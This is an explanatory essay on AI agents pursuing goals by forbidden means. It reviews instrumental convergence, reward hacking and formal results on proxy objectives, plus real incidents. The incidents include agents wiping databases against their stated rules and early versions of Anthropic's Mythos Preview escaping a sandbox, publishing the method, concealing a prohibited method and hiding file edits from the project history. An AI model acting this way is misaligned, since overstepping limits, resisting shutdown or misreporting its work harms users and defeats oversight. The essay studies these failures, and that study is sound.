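# Goal pursuit at all costs in AI systems, and whether capability outpaces the control of side effects

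## What pursuing a goal at all costs means

Goal pursuit at all costs is a failure in which an AI system pursues an objective by means that the person who set it would forbid, because the objective outweighs or omits every other concern. The idea began as a worry about machines that nobody had built yet. It is now also relevant to AI agents, which millions of people use to carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision.

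For example, a user whose laptop is almost full might ask an agent to free some disk space. The agent empties a few temporary folders, which frees little space, and then deletes a large folder of family photographs that has no other copy. The disk now has plenty of room, and the agent has fulfilled the literal request.

The *goal* is the outcome the agent works towards, here a disk with room on it. A *proxy objective* is a measurable target that stands in for what people want, such as the number of gigabytes freed. Developers may train a system to maximise it, or a user may tell the system to do so. Suppose the temporary files take up 20 gigabytes and the photographs 180. If the score counts only gigabytes freed, the plan the user had in mind scores 20 and the plan that also destroys the photographs scores 200, so an agent that is better at raising the score is more likely to arrive at the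 worse plan. Plain-language instructions have the same weakness. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call an instruction an "imperfect proxy" for what the user intends, since nobody can list everything they would mind.

The lost photographs are a *side effect*, which is a change in the world that the task did not call for and that someone has reason to mind. A *constraint* is a limit on the acceptable ways of doing the task. The user may state it ("leave my documents alone") or take it for granted, as nearly everyone would with photographs. *Recklessness* means ignoring either kind of limit to finish a task. The word describes conduct and does not imply a particular motive. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses it in nearly this sense, for "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task".

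*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tests whether an agent takes harmful shortcuts in everyday computer tasks. The researchers started with 40 ordinary tasks that their agent could already complete. They kept each instruction word for word and changed only the surroundings, so that a convenient shortcut would do harm, such as overwriting someone's file or loosening a permission. A safe route always remained. Of the 45 resulting tasks, the agent completed 28 safely and 17 (37.8%) while breaking a constraint. When a second model vetted each action before it ran, the number of unsafe completions fell from 17 to 15. Inability is a poor explanation for these violations, since the agent could do the underlying work. But the researchers planted the shortcuts by hand, so the 37.8% figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

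*OSGuard* measures outcomes and does not show what the agent had noticed before it acted. A case in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a collection of 108 long computer tasks, gives some evidence of this. An agent with an audio-mixing task noted that the machine had about 398 megabytes of disk space left, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio files anyway and filled the disk.

### Wrong goals, missing limits and misuse

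Three different failures can end in deleted photographs, and arguments about AI risk often slide from one to another.

The system may have the *wrong goal*, meaning that it pursues something other than what people wanted. *Misalignment Risks*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, describes two ways this can happen. The first is that developers specify the wrong goal. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, they rewarded points, and the system learned to circle and collect power-ups while crashing into other boats. It scored higher than any human player but never finished the race. The second is that the system learns a different goal even though the specification is right. In the game CoinRun, researchers rewarded a system for collecting coins, which were always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coins, the system kept running right.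 A disk-cleaning agent with a wrong goal might keep deleting files long after the user had enough space.

Or the system may have the right goal but *lack or override the limits* that people take for granted. The agent is freeing space for the user, as she asked, and would stop once there was enough. But the photographs carry no weight in its choice, or less weight than finishing the task. Something close to this happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, which runs software for car rental firms. According to a report in the AI Incident Database (2026), a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 met a credentials mismatch during routine work in a test environment. It deleted a storage volume without stopping to ask, using an access key from a file unrelated to its task. The company lost its live database and the backups stored with it, and spent 30 hours in crisis.

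HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* adds that the agent afterwards listed the safety rules in its instructions and admitted to violating every one. On the bare facts this is recklessness, because the agent finished its task by ignoring stated limits. But the confession cannot establish that the rules played any part in the agent's choice, since a language model that has to explain a disaster will produce a plausible account.

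The remaining failure is *misuse*, in which a person directs the system to do harm. For example, someone tells the agent to wipe a colleague's only copies, and it complies.

"At all costs" covers all cases of missing or overridden limits. It covers a wrong goal only if the system also pursues that goal by means people would forbid. This excludes the boat that went round in circles, which had the wrong goal but harmed nobody. It also excludes misuse, because the person who set the objective wanted the harm.

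An agent that merely lacks a limit may behave well once someone supplies it, whereas an agent pursuing a different goal has a reason to work around whatever limits people add. This difference matters even though a complete statement of the user's goal would mention the photographs, so that every missing limit could also be called a wrong goal. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) base their forecast of human extinction on wrong goals, which they think machines far more capable than people are very likely to have. Part of their case is instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals favour the same means, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Anthropic reported finding no goals beyond the assigned task in four incidents in which its models broke into outside computer systems. Evidence of missing limits is therefore not necessarily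 evidence for the extinction forecast.

Plain mistakes are also hard to tell apart from goal pursuit at all costs, because the damage looks the same. In July 2026 users complained that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), said the model tried to redefine a setting that points to the user's home folder and deleted the folder by accident, mostly where users had given it full access and no protection. He called it "an honest mistake". The real incidents closest to the opening example seem to be mistakes too. TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* describes a developer who asked the AI to clear a cache and lost a whole drive. The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, a blog post whose details deserve some caution, describes the same request at the Mythic Society, a heritage organisation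 in Bengaluru. A badly formed command erased about 15% of the archive, including photographs that were the only record of some sites. The agent tried to stop the deletion once it was under way, which a system pursuing its goal at all costs would be unlikely to do, but a safety filter blocked the attempt twice.

It is impossible to tell from a deleted folder alone which kind of failure caused it, and one model can be prone to several. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's own documentation for GPT-5.6 also describes the model choosing destructive alternatives instead of asking the user, which is much closer to recklessness than to a slip. Jones and colleagues distinguish between kinds of failure by checking the agent's written reasoning for deliberate steps towards the harmful result. They exclude ordinary mistakes because they think general improvements in capability will probably fix them. *Capability*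 here means the difficulty and length of the tasks a system can complete. If they are right, the mix of causes matters because improving capability should reduce the damage from slips, but not necessarily the damage from missing limits.

The best available count of the mix comes from Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, who collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. One report could have several causes:

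| What went wrong | Reports |
|---|---|
| The agent did something other than what the user asked, such as deleting files it should have archived | 76 |
| It did the right task on too wide a scope | 50 |
| It ignored an explicit instruction | 38 |
| The instruction had dropped out of its working context | 28 |
| It used a tool incorrectly | 27 |
| It followed an attacker's instructions hidden in a file or web page | 21 |

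Of the cases where the reports showed whether the user could recover, 40% involved some permanent loss. The reports are complaints and security findings, so they can't be used to calculate an incident rate per task. The categories also don't correspond neatly to wrong goals and missing limits. For example, an agent that deletes what it should archive may have misread the request and have no lasting aim of its own.

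### From King Midas to the paperclip maker

In Greek legend, King Midas wishes that everything he touches would turn to gold, gets his wish, and finds that he cannot eat. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, applied the moral to machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) recalled the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fetches water until the boy nearly drowns. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped it six months earlier. If people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, he warned, they need to be certain beforehand that they have given it the aim they actually want and not "a colorful imitation" of it. Wiener attributed much of the danger to speed, because the machine acts before anyone has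 the information to stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom emphasized intelligence instead. He imagined a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips or the means of making them. CeSIA uses the example to illustrate Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. IFLScience's *How A Super-Intelligent AI Designed To Make Paperclips Could End Up Killing* (2026) retold the story in September, with the moral that an AI need not be evil to destroy humanity. In December, the computer scientist Toby Walsh returned to the Midas legend in *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, an excerpt from his book *God AI*, which replaces the king's wish with a badly thought-out prompt (Walsh, 2026).

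### How developers build and test an agent

The machines in these stories receive one purpose and keep it. Present-day agents are developed differently. They are built around a large language model, which is *pretrained* to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The model picks up most of its knowledge this way, including a good deal about what people value.

The next stage is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and an automatic check or another model scores the results. Training then makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is a proxy objective. If it depends on whether the program passes its tests, the model can score as well by rewriting the tests as by repairing the program. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the proxy without doing what it was meant to measure. Zhong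 and colleagues found reports of similar behaviour outside training, from users whose agents had changed the tests and left the fault in place. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and respect limits. The unwanted tendencies that remain after this safety training are called *residual misalignment*.

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they act. This reasoning is the most direct evidence of what an agent was trying to do, but it can mislead. Anthropic at first concluded that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, as the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning. After further experiments, the company withdrew that conclusion and said it should not have relied on the models' statements alone.

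A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a *harness*, a program that gives the model a list of tools, carries out the commands it writes, returns the results to it and repeats the cycle, sometimes hundreds of times. The agent's *affordances* are the tools, permissions and access it has, and they limit the damage it can do, however capable it is. For example, an agent that can only read files cannot delete them. According to *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, Claude Code had enough access during a server move to delete both a site's live systems and its backups.

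Harnesses usually ask the user to approve risky commands, but people tire of the prompts and approve everything or switch them off. A *sandbox* is a closed-off environment that restricts which files or networks the agent can reach, but it doesn't protect the files inside it. In the 290 reports, Zhong and colleagues counted the harness among the causes 218 times and the model 168 times, so a deleted folder is not always evidence of the model's aims.

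Developers test for dangerous skills before release, often with *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which an agent must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in such exercises. The agents were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfigured sandbox gave it to them. Testing is also harder when a model recognises that it is probably being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*, because its good behaviour may then not carry over to real use. In Anthropic's incidents, however, the models mostly mistook the real internet for part of an exercise.

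Developers publish the results in a *system card*, a report on a model's abilities, tests and risks, such as Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A card covers only what the developer thought to test. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the incidents showed, partly because it had never run an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits.

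Two questions are in dispute. The first is whether capable systems cross limits in order to finish a task, or whether most of the damage comes from slips, loose permissions and misread requests. The second is whether control of side effects keeps up as capability grows. Wiener wanted human understanding of machines to develop in step with their performance, and Anthropic now writes that alignment and security must mature faster than capabilities advance. A more capable agent should make fewer slips and better understand what its user would mind. But it can also find more ways past an obstacle, and people will trust it with longer tasks and wider access. The two sides disagree about which of these effects is stronger.

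## The case that a fixed goal and enough capability lead to catastrophe

The most pessimistic view of whether control can keep up with capability is that it cannot, as long as the machine has a fixed objective. On this view the machine will eventually destroy things people care about, and greater capability brings that moment closer. Several writers built up the argument over two decades, each stressing a different part of it. Put together, its premises are roughly these:

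1. People give a machine a fixed objective that leaves out some of what they care about.
2. Becoming more intelligent does not lead the machine to adopt the missing values.
3. The machine chooses whichever course of action achieves its objective best.
4. For almost any objective, it helps to stay switched on, to keep the objective unchanged and to gain resources.
5. The things that the objective leaves out depend on resources that the machine could use for something else.
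6. A sufficiently capable machine can carry out its plans even when people try to stop it.

If all six hold, the machine takes what people depend on and nobody manages to stop it or change its aim.

The argument does not assume malice. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who forecast human extinction in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think indifference is dangerous enough. Yudkowsky had earlier written that the AI neither hates nor loves people, but they are made of atoms it could use for something else. The agent that cleared the laptop's disk likewise deleted the photographs without malice.

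### Why different goals favour the same means

The claim that almost any objective favours the same means comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) describes "drives", which are tendencies that any sufficiently advanced system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. His standard example, developed in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. Extra resources would help it play, so it has a reason to steal them and to copy itself onto other machines. If its designers put up barriers, it will treat them as more problems to solve. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalls that members of his lecture audiences stood up red-faced and screaming, while his nine-year-old nephew followed the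 logic easily.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea the name instrumental convergence. He disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an urge. Few people have a drive to fill out their tax return, yet most do it, since it averts trouble that would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. He lists five such intermediate goals, and for each he admits exceptions:

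| Intermediate goal | Why it helps | When it may not help |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | An agent that still exists can go on working towards its goal | The goal does not extend into the future |
| Keeping the same goal | The agent's future self will then pursue what it wants now | Others will only make a deal with an agent that visibly changes its goal |
| Better reasoning | Better decisions | Thinking costs more than it brings, or reliable advice is at hand |
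| Better technology | More output from the same inputs | Development costs more than the result is worth |
| More resources | Matter and energy serve almost any goal | Acquiring them is expensive, or rivals already hold them |

Modest goals do not necessarily avoid the problem. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to recheck the count, with ever smaller benefits but no reason to stop. As Bostrom says, this holds only if the agent loses nothing it cares about by checking. Even a slight preference for leaving things alone would end the process. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions the extreme case of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

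The thesis therefore establishes that many agents would have *a reason* to gain resources and resist shutdown, but not how strong that reason is compared with their other reasons. Some philosophers doubt that the inference works even for very capable agents. The agent in Bostrom's most worrying example has no competing reasons, because it wants only to calculate the digits of pi. It will cooperate with people while cooperation yields more digits, but will stop as soon as it expects to get more by destroying humanity, so its earlier cooperation would not have been evidence that it was safe.

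Bostrom notes that his orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and final goal are logically possible, not how easy it would be to build a particular one. The thesis implies that we can't rely on intelligence alone to produce decent values, but not that a system trained on an enormous body of human writing will lack them. To reach that stronger conclusion, the argument for catastrophe needs a separate reason to think that developers will fail to get the goal right.

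### What happens to whatever the objective leaves out

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives such a reason. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people define the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. Catastrophe then requires only a highly competent machine and people who cannot specify their preferences completely and correctly. Russell illustrates the difficulty of specifying preferences with stories about genies, in which the third wish is always to undo the first two.

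Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives an example from existing technology. An algorithm that selects social media posts to maximise clicks can show people what they like, but it can also change people so that their clicks become easier to predict. Russell expects it to learn to do so. Nothing in its objective rules out changing users' opinions. He writes only that the effect may be contributing to polarisation.

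In his best-known and more general version of the point, Russell says that a system optimising an objective that depends on only some variables will often push the others to extreme values, and that people may care about one of those. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, quotes his sentence and objects that it is not obviously true. Maximising something probably does drive the other variables to unusual values, but bringing it to an ordinary, plausible level might not.

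Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out mathematically when the claim holds. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world and wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, getting more of one feature means accepting less of another. The person can give the machine an objective that covers only some of these features. The machine then keeps improving its score on that objective, limited only by what is physically feasible.

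Their illustration is a recommendation system with four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The example also works with only revenue and well-being. Suppose the designer values these two equally, so that total value is their sum. Users' attention is limited, which the model represents by requiring that the squares of the two numbers add up to no more than 100. The system starts with low revenue and high well-being, and its objective is revenue alone.

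| Revenue (the objective) | Well-being (left out) | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 5.0 | 8.7 | 13.7 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 9.0 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

At first the designer benefits, because revenue rises a lot for a small loss of well-being. After the midpoint, each further gain in revenue is worth less to the designer than the well-being lost. The system continues because its score is still rising, and the designer ends up worse off than at the start. A weaker system that got stuck at 7.1 would have served the designer better.

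Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two general results. The first is that if the process settles, every omitted feature ends at its minimum. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise a feature that counts. That would increase the score, so the process would not have settled.

The second gives the exact conditions under which the damage has no limit. Changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad for the person, and an omitted feature must be able to fall low enough. In the table, well-being can't fall below zero, so the loss is limited. If well-being could keep falling, as it does when people come to serious harm, and each fall freed up a little more revenue, total value could fall without limit.

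Without these conditions the result can fail. Suppose that revenue and well-being were perfect substitutes, with a fixed budget of 100 units to divide between them. The total would stay at 100 even if well-being received nothing. But people rarely value things this way, because most goods matter more when they are scarce, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a suitable form of diminishing returns is enough to meet the first condition. The more serious limitation is that their theorem describes where optimisation leads if it goes on indefinitely, but gives no estimate of how capable a real system has to be before it passes the midpoint of the table.

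### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) conclude in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a designer who tried to fix this by adding the missing features to the objective would have to add a prohibitive amount.

Their model has a designer, an agent and an environment. The designer has preferences over *outcomes*, each of which is the whole course of events that follows from the agent's work. Each outcome has a true value between −1 and 1. These preferences are too complex to write down, so the designer gives the agent a proxy objective. The environment determines how likely each outcome is under each *policy*, a complete plan of behaviour. The agent knows the environment and carries out the policy with the highest expected score on the proxy.

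The proxy is *consequentialist*, meaning it scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. A *deontological* objective scores actions directly, as when developers train a system to imitate people. Consequentialist objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. But because these objectives don't specify a method, the agent is free to use one the designer never considered.

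Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baseline values. The first comes from an *uninformed policy*, which acts without any information about the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by a random, untrained neural network will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The best average value that such a policy can achieve is the *contemporary value*, which represents the designer's situation before anyone deploys an AI. The second comes from an *uninformed reward function*, a random goal given to an agent that knows the environment perfectly. A superintelligent robot with such a goal would rearrange the world to fit a meaningless pattern. The best average value that an agent with such a goal can achieve is the *primordial value*, which Marklund and colleagues take to be close to zero.

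Catastrophe means average performance below a safety threshold, which lies somewhere between these two levels. This is broader than the word's usual meaning. With the threshold at the contemporary value, an agent that leaves its designer even slightly worse off than having no agent counts as catastrophic. And since the average covers many possible environments and preferences, a catastrophic objective can still turn out well in some of them.

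Theorem 1 gives the least information that a proxy must carry about the designer's true preferences if the agent is to reach the threshold:

information ≥ (1 / attainability) × KL(threshold ‖ baseline)

- *Information* is the mutual information between the true preferences and the proxy, in bits. A designer cannot convey more bits than she sends, so the theorem also limits how short her code, feedback data or written principles can be.
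- *Attainability* is the probability that a capable agent trying to produce a particular outcome would succeed, averaged over the environments it might face. The formula uses the most attainable outcome.
- The *baseline* is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. The uninformed policy does not enter the formula. It only limits how high the threshold can be.
- *KL* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a threshold T and a baseline b it equals T log₂(T/b) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − b)). It grows as the baseline falls further below the threshold.

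A simplified case shows why the two factors multiply. Suppose every outcome is either safe, with value 1, or unsafe, with value 0, and one in a hundred is safe. The outcomes are sorted at random into a billion equal groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designer has to set the proxy before anyone knows which group that is. The agent later discovers the attainable group and picks the outcome in it with the highest proxy score.

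If the proxy carries no information about that group, the agent's pick is safe 1% of the time. Raising this to 50% takes at least

0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.99) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 ≈ 2.3 bits.

Although 2.3 bits is very little, the designer has to supply that much for every group, because the value of outcomes in one group can't be inferred from the value of outcomes in another. The proxy is in effect a contingency plan for a billion situations, so it needs about 2.3 billion bits.

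### Whether the amount is prohibitive

These 2.3 billion bits come to about 290 megabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. No one could write that much by hand, but developers train language models on far more text. The prohibitive conclusion therefore needs a much lower baseline or a much lower attainability. Lowering the baseline has a surprisingly weak effect, because it enters the formula only through a logarithm. With the threshold still at 0.5 and attainability at one in a billion, the figures are:

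| Baseline | KL factor | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.3 bits | 290 megabytes |
| One in a million | 9.0 bits | 1.1 gigabytes |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 165 bits | 21 gigabytes |
| 2 to the power of −8 trillion | 4 trillion bits | 500 million terabytes |

Only the last row is plainly out of reach. Marklund and colleagues have something like it in mind, and they argue for it with the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. The danger comes from an agent that is good at this job. If the agent does nothing, the utility company keeps its present, human-managed grid, and if it acts at random, it will struggle even to get a change accepted.

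Suppose the agent's objective rewards fewer outages and code that passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which the system triggers when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. So the agent loosens the limits, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Both measures improve while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. The company could forbid this trick after noticing it. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can patch any single failure, but think there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

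They then estimate how much data it would take to specify a safe objective. An outcome here is the full record of future requests, data and logs, and specifying one might take terabytes. Any particular record is very unlikely to be attainable, so the contingency plan has to cover millions or billions of them, which would take millions or billions of terabytes.

The weak step is treating the information needed to describe an outcome as the information needed to identify a safe one, since the KL factor depends only on the second. Writing out a novel takes roughly a megabyte, but in a numbered library where one book in a hundred is worth reading, pointing to a good one takes fewer than seven bits. The estimate would be right if the library contained every possible string of letters, because nearly all its books would be gibberish and singling out a readable one would take a large part of its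 text.

The question is which library a capable agent chooses from. An agent with a random goal might well fill the grid's records with gibberish, so a tiny baseline is not absurd. But Marklund and colleagues neither derive nor measure a baseline value for the grid. They prove how the required information depends on attainability and the baseline, but their claim that this amount is astronomical in practice rests on an informal estimate.

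### Whether the assumptions fit language-model agents

Theorem 1 also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. Under this assumption, an agent that learns that one outcome is terrible learns nothing about the value of another that differs from it by a single line in a log. The assumption is clearly false for language models. A model that has learned that people mind losing family photographs can infer that they would mind losing wedding videos.

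Marklund and colleagues reply with Theorem 2, which divides the outcomes into classes. All outcomes in a class have the same value, so the agent generalises perfectly within a class but not between classes. The formula is the same, except that it uses the attainability of the most attainable class. The bound remains large only if every class is hard to attain. They argue that this could be the case by assuming that the environment is deterministic and that the outcomes in a class are either all attainable or all unattainable. Under these assumptions, a class is no easier to attain than any single outcome in it.

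That assumption removes most of the benefit of generalising. "The grid runs normally all year" covers an enormous number of detailed records, and an agent that cannot produce one of them can usually produce another. If it could reach some class in half of all environments, the multiplier would fall from a billion to two and the bound from 290 megabytes to under five bits. That class could even be a bad one, such as "the grid is permanently destroyed", because the formula uses the most attainable class whatever its value. With a bound that low, the theorem would no longer establish that the agent is dangerous, though it would not show that the agent is safe. Marklund and colleagues leave more realistic forms of generalisation to future work. For language models, the key question is whether their grasp of human preferences extends to the unfamiliar outcomes that only a very capable agent could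 bring about.

The theorem also assumes that what the designer wants is independent of what is attainable, and that the proxy contains no other information about the environment. But real designers know a good deal about the world. A utility company, for example, knows which grid it has, so it does not need a plan for every conceivable one. The more of this knowledge designers put into the objective, the fewer contingencies the objective has to cover.

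Another assumption is that nobody revises the objective once the agent has started, but developers retrain models, and users interrupt and correct agents. Marklund and colleagues list continual learning of preferences as a possible remedy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that revision can work in a model where a person checks in at regular intervals and rewrites the objective to cover the features that matter most at that point. This guarantees improvement until those features are no more urgent than the rest, provided that the machine sacrifices nothing without gaining by it and changes the world slowly compared with how quickly people react. If the machine may behave arbitrarily badly between check-ins, switching it off immediately gives the best guarantee.

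Present-day agents meet the speed condition only some of the time. A person who approves each command can stop a bad one, but the agent at PocketOS did not ask for approval. Revision also protects people only if the agent allows it, and instrumental convergence implies that an agent that fully maximises its current objective has a reason not to. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposes replacing the fixed objective with the aim of satisfying human preferences, which the machine starts out uncertain about and learns about from what people do. Such a machine has some reason to let people switch it off, because their attempt to do so is evidence that it has misjudged what they want. Russell acknowledges that much of this programme is still an open research problem.

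The most important assumption is that the agent fully maximises. Omohundro thought that advanced systems would come to do so on their own. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste its resources, so a system able to modify itself has an incentive to remove such inconsistencies. Bostrom was less convinced, because an agent that does not expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and removing them takes effort.

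Language-model agents fall well short of the ideal. The agent in the *OSGuard* tests passed up most of the harmful shortcuts, which suggests it was not pursuing task completion alone. Their training is also mixed, since pretraining on human writing is closer to a deontological objective, while reinforcement learning rewards results. Developers usually stop reinforcement learning early or keep the model close to its pretrained version, and Marklund and colleagues describe both practices as ways of limiting capability. They prove separately that an agent with sufficiently limited capability can do better than the contemporary value even with a poor proxy.

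They write that their results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces. Even if that is true, the results may not apply to the systems themselves, because a deployed model has fixed parameters and, as they concede, is not explicitly optimising a consequentialist objective. It might still behave as if it were, and they leave it to future research to establish when such a system is safe.

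## The case that remaining misalignment costs more as capability grows

An AI system can do serious damage without maximising anything perfectly, and the damage can grow even as the system becomes better behaved. Anthropic argued this about its own model Claude Mythos Preview in the model's April 2026 system card. The company calls the model its best-aligned on essentially every dimension it can measure, meaning the model's conduct comes closest to what its developers want. It also believes the model "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it has released.

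This argument depends only on some misalignment remaining and on people relying more on a better model, so it applies even without a hidden goal or a superintelligence.

### Why a better guide can be more dangerous

Anthropic compares the model to a mountaineering guide. A seasoned guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire her for harder climbs, and she can take them to the most remote parts of those climbs. Her clients may therefore be in more danger than the novice's.

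Greater capability can make a model more dangerous in three ways. First, its failures can do more harm, especially when it is as good at breaking into computer systems as Mythos Preview. In a test by an outside partner, an early version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. No other leading model had done this. Second, a more capable model tends to choose methods that the average user finds less intuitive, so a casual check is less likely to reveal a problem. Third, because it usually works well, people give it more access and watch it less.

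Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, object that the comparison makes the risk look voluntary. A client can decline a climb, but in their view people are more like passengers on a plane, with AI as the engine. If so, the problem is worse than the comparison suggests, because people who can't opt out can't limit their exposure.

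### When a falling rate is not enough

The argument comes down to a formula:

expected harm = number of uses × rate of harmful acts per use × average severity

Suppose a company replaces its coding agent with a newer model that is ten times less likely to do something harmful on any given task. Customers like it and give it five times as many tasks. They also let it work on live systems, so each harmful act does five times as much damage on average. These figures are invented.

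| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per month | 1 million | 5 million |
| Harmful acts per task | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Harmful acts per month | 1,000 | 500 |
| Average cost of each | $100 | $500 |
| Expected harm per month | $100,000 | $250,000 |

There are half as many harmful acts, but the total harm is two and a half times as large. The break-even condition is:

growth in uses × growth in severity = fall in the rate

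Here uses and severity together grow by a factor of 25, while the rate falls by a factor of only 10. If the average cost had only doubled to $200, the combined growth would also have been a factor of 10, and the harm would have stayed at $100,000.

The formula is true by definition, so the dispute is about how the three quantities change. It also leaves out benefits. In this example, expected harm per task falls from 10 cents to 5, and the total rises only because people hand over more tasks, each of which presumably does them some good. A larger total therefore doesn't prove that the newer model is worse overall. The case against it is stronger if harm per task rises too, which would require severity to grow more than tenfold. The guide comparison allows for this, since harder climbs put each client in more danger.

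Averages can also hide where the harm comes from. The newer model's $250,000 could consist of 499 mishaps at $100 each and one deleted database at about $200,000. A developer who tested the model on 10,000 typical tasks before release would expect to see one harmful act, but would have only a 1 in 500 chance of seeing the deletion.

Anthropic ran into this problem with Mythos Preview, when a 24-hour safety review missed the model's most concerning behaviour, which emerged only during later, monitored use. It was the first time Anthropic had held such a review before letting staff use a model widely as an agent. Anthropic says that many of the worst acts are so rare that finding them takes a large number of transcripts, and that its automated tests have trouble imitating very long working sessions.

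### What Mythos Preview did

Anthropic staff began using the first early version on 24 February 2026. By the time the system card came out six weeks later, the company had observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving early versions.

In one case, a researcher asked an early version of a model to end a single evaluation that had stopped producing useful results. The model ended all similar evaluations, including those of every other user, despite specific warnings to be careful. A much weaker model with the same access could have done this, so the incident illustrates the danger of wide access more than that of greater ability.

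Ability mattered more in a test where a simulated user told an early version of the model to break out of a closed environment and send the researcher a message. The model gained broad internet access and sent the message as instructed. Then, without being asked, it posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. The environment was separate from the system running the model, and Anthropic says the test did not show that the model could reach its own parameters or any internal systems.

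Some early versions also hid what they had done. One accidentally obtained the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method. It worked out an answer independently instead of reporting this, and reasoned that its submission should not look too accurate. Another edited files without permission and made sure the changes would not appear in the project's history.

Anthropic's monitoring gives some idea of how often such things happened:

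| Behaviour | Reported frequency | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round a restriction to finish a task | Under 0.01% of completions | Still present, to a lesser extent |
| Clearly dishonest behaviour | Under 0.0002% of completions | No clear case |
| Putting confidential material on web pages that outsiders could reach | Under 0.0002% of completions | Still present, very occasionally |
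| Clear cover-ups | Under one in a million coding transcripts | No clear case |

A *completion* is a single response from the model, and one task can involve many of them. At the upper limit of 0.01%, a million completions would include 100 attempts to get around a restriction. Anthropic adds that the attempts it detected were never subtle and often failed, which is some evidence against the worry that a capable model's methods are hard to follow.

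The final version appears much better. Anthropic changed the training several times with these behaviours in mind, and it has not seen the final model misbehave as severely or try to deceive. The model still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake. The absence of cover-ups is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were already rare. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, Anthropic would need about three million transcripts without any cover-ups.

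The early versions are still the best illustration of the argument. Anthropic says they were less prone to unwanted actions than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, and looked safer on every test that isolated the model's own inclinations. It attributes the extra risk to greater capability and the new uses that came with it. But showing that the model had passed the break-even point would require the number of uses and the average severity for both models, which a list of incidents doesn't provide.

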